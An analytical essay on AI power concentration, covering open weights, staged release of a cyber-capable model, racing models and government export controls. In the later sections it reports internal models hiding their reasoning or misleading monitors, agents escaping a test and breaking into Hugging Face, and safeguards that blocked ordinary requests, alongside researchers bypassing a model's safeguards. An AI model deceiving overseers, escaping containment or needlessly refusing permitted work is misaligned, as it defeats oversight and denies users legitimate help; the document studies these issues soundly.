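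Training the next model is even more unequal. In 2023 Howard thought that a rival could enter the field for about $100 million, well within the budget of any of the world's 2,000 largest companies. He also thought volunteers might pool their gaming computers to train models together. Konwinski now estimates that a new frontier model costs billions of dollars in total, and Kimi K3 came from a company with Alibaba's backing. Open weights also don't reveal all the methods behind a model. In a video for investors that Willison transcribed, Anthropic says that it keeps finding "compute multipliers", which are improvements that let it train an equally good model on fewer chips. If a method gives a fourfold multiplier, a rival without it would need 100 chips to do what Anthropic does with 25. Anthropic was selling shares at the time, so it had a strong incentive to stress an advantage that is "hard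 to replicate".

Wide access does take some of the leader's compute away from research. A post on the newsletter benn points out that chips serving customers can't also train the next model. If a leader uses 60,000 of its 100,000 chips to serve customers, it has 40,000 left for research, fewer than a rival with 50,000 chips and no customers. But customers also pay for new chips, so the rival's advantage is temporary, and it helps only if someone funds the rival in the meantime.

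### What open models do to prices

Some economists also see reasons to expect market concentration. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra point out that training a model has a high fixed cost, while serving one more customer costs little. If training costs $2 billion, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $20 from each, while one with 10 million has to recover $200. The bigger company can charge less, win more customers and pull further ahead. Korinek and Vipra also worry about vertical integration, where one company owns several stages of production and can favour its own products. A model developer that also sells coding software, for example, might favour that software over its rivals'. They nevertheless describe competition so far as fierce.

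Open models help to keep it that way. Suppose a task is worth $100 to a customer if the best closed model does it and $80 if an open model does it, and that several hosting companies offer the open model at its running cost of $10. The customer gains $70 from the open model, so will pay a price p for the closed one only if

100 − p ≥ 80 − 10, which means p ≤ 30

Without the open model, the leader could charge almost $100. The open model therefore saves the customer about $70 even if nobody uses it. But if the open model falls behind and its work is worth only $40, the leader can charge $70. Open models currently trail the frontier by months, and their effect on prices depends on that gap staying small.

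Big Technology argues that this pressure is already strong. Chinese open-weight models, and heavy spending by Google, Meta and SpaceX, have left perhaps five to seven companies near the top, where people once expected one or two. Big Technology predicts that the companies with the best products will profit, and so will those that own the compute. Open weights can therefore weaken a monopoly on models while making the owners of data centres more powerful. This may help explain why Nvidia, which sells the chips, and Microsoft, which rents them out, signed the letter supporting open weights.

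Labs also keep frontier models on sale because they need the revenue. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says that labs earn back much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. This gives labs a reason to sell access quickly, but not to give away the weights.

### Who has gained so far?

The best evidence on individual workers is encouraging. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant let them resolve 15% more problems an hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents improved most, while the best ones gained little. But when Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser, owners who were already doing well earned more and those who were struggling did worse. The results may differ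 because support agents get help with a narrow, familiar task, while business owners have to judge which advice to follow.

Use also varies widely between countries. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Singapore's use of Claude was about 4.6 times what its share of the world's working-age population would predict, while Nigeria's was about a fifth of its predicted level. Other chatbots may be more popular in some places, so these figures are a rough guide to overall AI use.

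None of these studies measures power. An agent who resolves more problems an hour may get no pay rise, and the employer may decide to hire fewer agents. Access can spread skill quite evenly and still leave most of the money and nearly all the decision-making with the people who had them before.

### What outside users find

The argument for broad access is stronger for discovery. Altman said in an interview with Cheeky Pint (2026), *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*, that models had been good at finding security flaws for some time, but people hadn't yet pointed them at most of the code on the internet. They had recently found serious flaws in PHP, an old programming language that many websites still use. He expects many more as the search widens. One company could search a great deal of public code by itself, but it can't see the private software inside every bank and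 hospital. The people who run those systems can, and unlike the company, they know which parts matter most. But attackers can make the same discoveries, which is one of the main arguments for holding a model back.

A developer's many customers can also restrain it, even if they have little compute. The writer Alex Chalmers, quoted by Belshaw in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, argues that if hospitals, courts, unions and professional bodies each set terms for how they use AI, the labs "must satisfy many masters" and can't simply capture one regulator. But Chalmers concedes that this does not reduce the concentration of production, because a handful of labs still control the most powerful models.

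Konwinski proposes giving outsiders compute as well as openness, through a research commons funded by public and charitable money. Independent scientists there could use state-of-the-art models and enough chips to work at the frontier. He compares the commons with the early internet, whose inventors kept its basic protocols open to everyone. The comparison is a little too hopeful, because protocols, unlike chips, cost almost nothing to copy, and a few companies came to dominate search, social media and cloud computing even though the protocols were open.

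He admits that a commons couldn't match the largest labs' budgets, but it could still be useful. With 2,400 of the chips in the earlier example, a tenth of the large company's supply, it could search the 100,000 files and give the public its own answer in 20 hours. The large company would need two hours, and the small firm almost three months.

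## When is it safer to hold a model back?

One argument for holding a model back is that defenders need a head start. If a developer releases a model that is good at finding security flaws, defenders and attackers start searching on the same day. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, while defenders have to fix all of them and persuade users to install the updates. Another argument is that a company well ahead of its rivals can spend time on safety, and may not be able to once everyone has its model.

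### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes what Anthropic's security team found before the announcement. Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in) only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it 181 times. Engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview one evening for a way to run their own code on someone else's machine, and had a complete exploit the next morning.

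Anthropic was more worried about exploits than about the flaws themselves. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names exploits as a main reason for the limited release. A criminal needs an expert's help to use a list of flaws, but not to use a finished attack.

The search was also cheap. The team put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, had the model rank the files by how likely they were to contain flaws, and had separate copies search the most promising ones. Another copy then checked the results. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

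Some of the showcase discoveries were less dangerous than they sound. The video software FFmpeg used the number 65,535 to mark parts of a picture that didn't yet belong to any section. If someone builds a picture with 65,536 sections, a real section gets that number too. The program then can't distinguish that section from the unassigned parts, and it writes data in the wrong place. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the mistake, but Carlini and colleagues think the bug would be hard to turn into a working attack.

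### Who got it, and what they found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that eleven organisations would use the model to secure their own systems. They were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

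By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026). Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged that the model had a lower false-alarm rate than human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and its figures show how much slower the later steps were.

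| Open-source flaws that the model or a reviewer rated serious | Number by 22 May |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, almost all by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real, among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real and confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | About 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Many of the reports were recent, so maintainers would eventually fix more than 75. But some maintainers, often volunteers, had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

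The value of a head start depends on how long repairs take. Let D be the months before attackers get a comparable model, and F the months from finding a flaw to users installing the fix. Attackers with that model can then exploit the flaw for

F − D months, or not at all if F is less than D

Anthropic allows up to 90 days for a fix and another 45 before it publishes the details, so F can easily be four and a half months. With a four-month head start, a flaw found on the first day would be exposed for about two weeks, and one found three months later would be exposed for three and a half months.

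Publishing a fix can make things worse for a while. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that the fix shows attackers where the flaw was before many machines have installed it. A hospital that updates its software once a year may gain little from Glasswing, even if its suppliers fix flaws quickly.

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and said those companies might release them without safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which suggests an even earlier date. Restricting a model could therefore give defenders some useful months, but it couldn't keep the capability from attackers permanently.

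### The price of choosing who goes first

Glasswing gave its partners a commercial advantage as well as better security. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and they had months to use a tool that a competing start-up couldn't. At one partner bank, Mythos helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. Customers of banks without Mythos didn't have that protection. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 organisations had Mythos after the June expansion.

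Outsiders also had to take much of the original case on trust. R&D World reports that Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic gave no false-positive rate for its cyber tests and didn't compare Mythos with the standard tools programmers use to find bugs. The May update partly addresses the first objection. About 9% of the flaws that reviewers checked weren't real, and many of the real ones were less serious than the model had estimated. Anthropic still hasn't published a systematic comparison with standard tools.

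For flaws it couldn't yet describe, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from its written reports. Once it releases a report, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the report existed in April. That proves Anthropic had the finding, but not that the flaw was as serious as it claimed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, accepted Anthropic's account partly because the world's biggest technology and security firms had joined, and the project would quickly have backfired if the model didn't work. I find this persuasive evidence of the model's basic capability, but weaker evidence that everyone else had to wait.

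Restricting access also helps a developer commercially by making its models harder to copy. Xataka (2026) notes that OpenAI had just broken up a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which OpenAI blamed partly on people linked to the Chinese company Moonshot. Safety and commercial motives can both support restricting access in April, but a company worried about misuse should widen access later, as defenders catch up or safeguards improve, while one protecting its lead would prefer to keep access limited.

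Anthropic has widened access to Mythos by selling Claude Fable, the same underlying model with safeguards against risky requests, to the public. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research and Mythos scored 75.3%, so most customers lose very little. Security teams and biologists can apply for fewer restrictions. The price of Mythos-class access has also fallen, from $25 to $8 per million tokens (pieces of text) that a user sends in.

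The safeguards also have drawbacks. When the first version of Fable came out, Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the safeguards interrupted roughly 5% of ordinary requests and sent a sometimes absurdly broad range of biology questions to a weaker model. Fable's limits on frontier AI research may slow a dangerous race, but they also hold back Anthropic's competitors.

Google followed a similar plan with Gemini 4 Argon. Xataka reports that the model went first to selected security workers through a programme called Fairwind, with paying customers to follow after more safety tests. Google published the performance results itself, and few outsiders could check them. OpenAI has also limited GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology and drug research, to approved organisations. A head start helps defenders less in biology, because vaccines and better air filters take far longer than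 a software patch. A restriction meant to prevent biological attacks may therefore have to last for years.

Staged access can also fail on the first day. Tech Trenches says an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. A few intruders are much less dangerous than a general release, but they may include the skilled attackers the restriction was meant to stop.

### A race in which safety costs speed

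The second argument would apply even if no customer ever misused a model. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest

c − s

wins the race. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

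A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is called enmity. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e = 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that skill matters more than skimping on safety. The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

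Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2. Team A has a capability of 1.6 and team B has 1.2. The outcome depends on what the teams know.

If neither team knows even its own capability, a team that cuts safety a little raises its chance of winning only slightly, and makes a disaster more likely in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. In this example the two effects balance at s = 1, so both teams take every precaution and there is no disaster.

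If each team knows only its own capability, the equilibrium safety level is c/2. Weak teams take risks because they would otherwise probably lose, and strong teams give up some safety to stay ahead of them. Team A chooses a safety level of 0.8 and wins, with a 20% chance of disaster.

If both capabilities are public, A can calculate exactly how much safety it can choose without falling behind B. It chooses 0.4, the size of its lead, which gives it a score of 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2. B can match that only by taking no precautions, and then its victory would certainly be a disaster. So A wins, and the risk of disaster is 60%.

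The next table adds a case in which B is much weaker, and the average over all possible pairs of teams.

| Capabilities | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1.6, B = 1.2 | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| A = 1.6, B = 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Average | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Knowing more about rivals therefore raises the risk on average in this example, and this result made the paper well known. But the second row shows that a secure lead helps, because A has no reason to cut corners when everyone can see that it is far ahead. The racing argument against openness is that sharing can shrink this lead and so raise the risk. If A shared enough of its work to lift B from 0.4 to 1.2, the risk would rise from 0% to 60%.

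The strength of the effect depends on the number of teams and the enmity between them. With five teams instead of two, the average risks rise to 60%, 67% and 67%. If enmity falls by half, the two-team averages are 0%, 19% and 23%. The information result can also partly reverse. With e = 0.25 and μ = 0.5, where the teams are fairly friendly and cutting corners matters a lot, the risk is 73% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everything is public.

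The model counts any AI that works as intended as a success, even if its owner intends to use it to take over a country. Someone who worries mainly about concentrated power could therefore accept every equation and still prefer a closer race. The model also treats capabilities as fixed, so a team that finds itself far behind loses. In practice, that team might try to catch up, as Stalin did in August 1945 when he responded to the American lead by putting hundreds of thousands of people to work on a bomb.

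It may also be wrong to model AI development as a single race. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues modelled a longer race in which developers copy whichever strategies have been doing well. When a race can be won quickly, developers that ignore safety tend to win, which harms everyone else. When winning takes much longer, society would benefit from *more* risk-taking under some conditions, so a rule that always demands caution can do harm. AI today has features of both kinds of race, since companies compete through many models but may believe that one of them will decide the winner.

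### Which things should a leader share?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked what these races imply for publishing. He thought sharing was mostly good in the near term, because anyone can reuse an idea at almost no cost. In the long term, he worried mainly that openness would let rivals catch up with the leader. If making a system safe takes three extra months, a leader four months ahead can do the work and still finish first. If openness cuts its lead to one month, it has to skip two months of that work or lose the race.

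He also granted that openness makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI. His answer was to share selectively, and he saw most value in letting outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans and goals. This is sensible because publishing weights gives a rival the whole model, while publishing a safety technique can help the rival be careful without speeding it up much.

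Keeping a model off the market is also different from keeping it secret. Withholding Mythos protected some of Anthropic's lead, but the company published the model's test scores, which showed rivals how far ahead it was. In the racing model, withholding a model while revealing the lead is the worst combination when the lead is small.

### Do leaders spend their lead on safety?

Amodei argues that a company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, and that this works best when the company is in the lead. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing to superintelligence to set an example draws others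 into that race as well as the race towards safer practices. He adds that the company could set the same example from second place.

In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports Amodei's defence that Anthropic showed restraint by holding Mythos back for four months and turning away companies under Chinese control. Both decisions probably cost it money. But Anthropic's staff could use Mythos during those months. In the racing model, safety slows down the building of the AI. Withholding a finished product from customers doesn't necessarily do that, and can even free chips for research. So the Mythos delay is much better evidence for the misuse argument than for the racing argument. Anthropic's later decision to postpone a training run by six weeks supports the racing argument better, though the delay was short.

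Hiding a lead may backfire if other AI companies hear rumours of a secret model, assume the worst and cut their own testing. Fear of a German atomic bomb was a major reason for the Manhattan Project, though Germany never came close to building one. In the table, a leader who is far ahead but can't see it still accepts a 20% risk, which falls to zero when both capabilities are public. Revealing a large lead could calm everyone down or persuade the followers to spend much more. The model behind the table can't be used to predict which, because it doesn't include spending by followers.

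### Too dangerous for the public, but safe enough for research?

Patel thinks the usual argument for restricting a model's release also counts against using the model inside the company. If a company doesn't trust its safeguards enough to let the public use a model, he says, it shouldn't let that model build its successor, which is a far more dangerous job. He compares restricting a model while using it this way to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with the baby. Under his rule, a company couldn't use a model to develop a more capable one until the public had been using it for at least 90 days.

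His reasoning works well when the danger is the model's own conduct. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* repeats Axios's claim that some internal models hid how they reached their answers, or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. A model that does this could plant flaws in the next model's training data, and checking users' identities wouldn't prevent that. NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* reports that some of the companies' employees want tight limits on who can use the strongest systems, while others think internal use is itself a considerable risk.

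The argument is weaker when the danger is human misuse, because a public release lets millions of strangers use the model. In-house use doesn't create this problem, which counts against Patel's claim that the problems a company must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor. Suppose a safeguard stops 99.9% of harmful requests. If the public makes a million such requests, about 1,000 succeed. If a company's staff make ten, the expected number of successes is 0.01. So a model with this safeguard could be too dangerous to sell but reasonably safe to use in-house.

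Legitimate and malicious requests can also be impossible to tell apart. A Mozilla engineer testing a repair and a criminal planning a theft may both ask for a working Firefox exploit. A company can solve this by finding out who is asking, which is practical for its own staff or 200 partners but hard for every paying customer.

This objection is weaker against Patel's rule than against his slogan, because the rule doesn't ask companies to publish an unrestricted model. He would let them build safeguards first, and he thinks the public version might reasonably refuse to do frontier AI research. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its research once Fable had been on sale for long enough. The public would get the version with safeguards, and researchers outside the company would have three months to look for bad behaviour in the same underlying model. They might still miss a lot, since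 auditors who see only a model's answers have done badly at finding hidden loyalties.

The rule would also have caused a long delay. Anthropic's staff first used an early Mythos in late February, and the first Fable went on sale in June. Given those dates, the staff would have had to wait more than six months, until September, before using that class of model to build a better one. A company facing such a wait would be tempted to release the model before its safeguards were ready. The rule could then cause some of the misuse that staged access is meant to prevent, unless someone outside the company had to approve the safeguards.

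The hacking skill that made Mythos dangerous in the hands of strangers would also help a model escape from its developer's own computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A company that withholds a model because of its hacking skill therefore also has reason to restrict it more tightly inside the company, even if every employee is honest.

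### When each argument is strongest

The case for holding a model back is strongest when users could quickly do serious harm with it, a few organisations can fix most of the weaknesses they would exploit, and nobody else is about to release a similar model. Mythos nearly met these conditions in April 2026. A few dozen companies and projects maintain software that billions of people use, and no comparable model was on general sale. I think the restriction was right at that point, though the choice of partners needed more outside scrutiny. The case weakened over the following months as rivals improved and Anthropic learned to sell a version with safeguards.

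The racing argument holds only if the leader is far ahead and slows its research. Today's leading companies are only months apart, and a company that withholds a model usually keeps using it. Restricting a model would reduce this risk more if the restriction also limited the company's own use. That limit is the part of Patel's proposal most worth keeping.

The case for releasing a model is stronger than the case for holding it back once a comparable open-weight model exists, because attackers can use that model while law-abiding defenders without approval have only weaker tools. Release also makes more sense when repairs depend on thousands of small organisations that no developer would think to give access. If the main fear is what the company's own leaders might do with the model, a restriction they design and supervise offers very little protection.

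## Does government control solve the problem?

If a company's leaders can't be relied on to restrain themselves, the obvious alternative is to put the state in charge. Voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, while a founder who controls most of a company's votes may be accountable to nobody. A government also has counterintelligence agencies to protect model weights from theft, and it can order every developer in the country to stop, which no company can do to its rivals.

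The objection is that a government already has an army, police and prisons. A company executive plotting a coup would have to get control of the state's weapons, but a president with the best AI system would control them from the start. On this view, a government project removes one of the main obstacles to the worst outcome.

### Proposals for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for state involvement in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project with the leading labs by 2027 or 2028, arguing that no start-up could handle superintelligence or keep it from Chinese spies. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry as You Know It Died Today*).

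Cost is another argument for a state project. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the trillion-dollar computing cluster Aschenbrenner imagined, which would use a fifth of America's electricity, would probably be too expensive for any company. But Belfield doubts that the government would take over the labs, because it would have to buy them for trillions of dollars or seize them, and their owners would fight a seizure in court.

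He proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the big AI companies. His model is the F-35 fighter program, which America leads and allies help to fund. That program is notorious for running late and over budget. The partners would buy chips together and train one frontier model as a pilot. If that went well, they would build bigger clusters and gradually absorb the remaining private and national projects. Companies would still be allowed to train frontier models, but chipmakers would sell the newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership.

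Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. He ranks a purely national project as more prone to misuse than either an allied project or private companies. These rankings are his own judgements, and they don't show how large the differences are. He concedes that his plan would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", though he expects rising costs to leave very few projects anyway.

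The answer then depends on how well the allies could restrain the United States. Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions and to notify or consult the others. The allies' main leverage would be the threat to leave. The computers would be in the United States, under American guard, so an ally that left couldn't take back a finished model. It could withhold chips or chipmaking machines needed for the next model, which on Belfield's schedule would come one or two years later. That threat might discourage a slow abuse of power, but withholding supplies would take effect too late to stop a quick one.

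### One project or several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single merged project with several separate ones on security, racing and abuse of power. It describes itself as a rough note and tentatively concludes that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good.

Security looks like the best reason to merge. Suppose thieves have a 10% chance each year of stealing the weights from any one of three companies, and the three risks are independent. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is

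1 − 0.9³ = 27%

A single project would be safer if its risk of theft stayed below 27%, which seems easy with the government's help. But a more valuable target would attract more capable thieves, and if the project kept all three companies' staff, spies would have as many people to approach. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than China, which has the skill and would have more reason to try.

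A government can also protect several companies without merging them. In 2024, according to Belfield, no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. The top levels, meant to stop states, involve intrusive vetting, limits on foreign travel and work in windowless rooms. If only one company adopted these rules, it would lose staff to its competitors, so Belfield expects companies to adopt them only if the government makes them mandatory for all. The government could impose them on four companies as easily as on one.

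A merger would stop Western companies from cutting corners to beat one another. But it would also end their competition to look safer than one another, and regulation might reduce corner-cutting without a merger. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If pooling chips put America further ahead, it could slow down at the most dangerous point without falling behind. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan. And a government that had justified the project to voters as a race against China would find it politically difficult to pause.

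The arithmetic from the security example also applies to abuse of power. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the people running any given project will try to seize power. The chance that somebody tries is then 27% with three projects and 10% with one. Three projects are still safer overall if rivals stop more than about 63% of the attempts that would have succeeded without them, since 0.27 × 0.37 is about 0.10.

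Forethought gives good reasons to think rivals would help a lot. They have the expertise to find a secret loyalty and a motive to expose it, and they force each other to sell good systems to the public. A single project could keep its best system to itself without losing customers to a rival. It would probably also work more closely with the White House, because several projects would have to share the president's attention. The 10% figure is also too favorable to a government project, because a leader who misused it would probably already have soldiers.

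A single project could have safeguards, such as letting companies compete to sell services built on its models and legally barring it from lobbying or buying newspapers. Forethought objects that a project with enough power could ignore these policies, whereas a company that ignores its competitors goes out of business. This is the most convincing part of its case. Its claim that a single project would probably not improve security and reduce racing enough to outweigh the danger is much less certain, as it admits.

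### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government controlled who could use two frontier models without owning the project that developed them. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

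The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says every model it tested could write the same code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but its results were specific enough for others to check. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the danger.

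Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will get the item. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter. Commerce had sent such letters before, mostly about chip exports to particular customers in China, but never one that covered every foreigner.

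It was also unclear whether Anthropic had exported anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends Fable a question never receives its weights or code. Commerce could reply that foreign labs can copy part of a model through distillation. But its rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce didn't already have it. On 23 June, a legal technology firm with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

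Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let a group of approved American organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and Fable became available again the next day. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them, and a lot of computing power for testing and research.

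### The request to OpenAI

On the day of the first retreat, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of "trusted partners". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government had asked for the limited launch. Bloomberg reported that 20 partners were using the models through Amazon's cloud, according to The Stack. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI shared customers' names with officials, who gave feedback.

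| Model | What the government did | Legal basis | Who got access first | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Required a licence for all foreign users, 12 June | Export control law | Approved US organisations, 26 June | Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June |
| Claude Fable 5 | The same | The same | No customers until 1 July | Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited launch, 26 June | No order; OpenAI called it voluntary | A small group whose names OpenAI shared with officials | OpenAI planned a general release within weeks |

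OpenAI linked the arrangement to an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June. The order told agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers could show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. The scheme didn't exist yet. OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of government access process to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from the people who needed them.

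Cooperation was also voluntary only in a limited sense by then. In July, a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models (S&P Global, 2026). A company that remembers what happened to Fable will find it hard to refuse a government request.

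### Who gained from the restrictions

The government showed that it could cut off worldwide access to a model on a Friday evening, faster than any board or court has acted against an AI company. But the order cut off customers and did not stop Anthropic's American staff from using Fable and Mythos or training their successors. For about two weeks, a restriction meant to keep a dangerous capability out of foreign hands brought Anthropic closer to exclusive access. It may have been justified as protection against hackers, but it did not limit the power of the people who build the models.

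Government testers also get their own head start on the public. The cooperation Anthropic described was mostly testing and research, but its partners included national security agencies, and some American agencies break into foreign networks as part of their job. An agency that finds an unknown software flaw while testing a model can report it for repair or keep it for its own use. The June order provided for a clearing house to handle software flaws, which could help if agencies report what they find.

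Companies with good connections may gain too. Roytburg and Nolan quote Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, who says the US has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules. Other critics fear that officials could use it to favour some companies, and that rejected companies would have no way to appeal. Approved organisations also get a commercial head start, as Anthropic's partners did in April.

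Amazon's role shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such a system without published criteria, because they can't tell an honest warning from successful lobbying. Amazon's researchers found the bypass, and the Wall Street Journal reported that its chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Amazon also sells Claude through its cloud business, so it stood to lose money from the suspension. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the conversation, though he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He also acknowledged that the State, Defense and Energy departments didn't have to approve the letter.

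Some people suspected that the administration was targeting Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests a broader worry about hacking, although Anthropic had received an order rather than a request. Alberto went further and predicted that the public would be kept permanently behind the frontier, but he was wrong about at least one model, Fable, which was back on sale within a week.

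### Countries with no frontier developer

Most people in the world have no vote in a US company or the US government, so it makes little difference to them which one decides who may use the best models. The June order treated allies and adversaries alike. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before release, but the order made no exception for British users. When approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back, Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over its foreign partners.

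Some allies of the United States have bargaining power. Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories are essential for making advanced chips, and Canada, France and the Nordic countries have plenty of electricity. Belfield suggests that these countries could threaten to build a rival project together if the United States shut them out. He calls this very much a second-best option, and doubts that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan would risk losing American protection against China.

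Under his plan, allies could use the shared model over the internet through an API, or licensed organisations in each country could hold a copy of the weights. He compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations abroad, where inspectors check how the stations use it. A local copy would be much harder for Washington to switch off than an API, though inspectors would limit how its holder could use it.

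Poorer countries outside the alliance have less to offer. Belfield argues on moral grounds that everyone should share the benefits of AI because everyone shares its risks. But he observes that many international agreements look more like deals. Under the Nagoya Protocol, for example, countries that supply genetic material get a share of what others earn from it. A country might similarly trade data, or a promise to prevent misuse on its territory, for access to AI. He leaves open how much bargaining power that would give it.

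A more ambitious answer is for governments to build AGI together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores how desirable and practical that would be, and *An international project to develop AGI*, also from Forethought, includes a draft treaty. Forethought presents both as unfinished work from a line of research it doesn't currently plan to continue.

Until something like that exists, open-weight models are the most dependable choice for a government that fears losing access. Most states could afford enough chips to run a large one such as Kimi K3, but they would get new versions only if a Chinese company chose to keep publishing them.

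## Which rules could expose a hidden lead or limit its use?

A government can influence how the leaders of an AI project use it without running the project itself. It can make developers report what they have built, put inspectors in their offices, or bar a new model from certain work for a few months. It can also require companies to ensure that no one person inside them can use the model for private ends. Weak versions of some of these rules already exist, and in the autumn of 2026 people in and around the industry proposed stronger ones.

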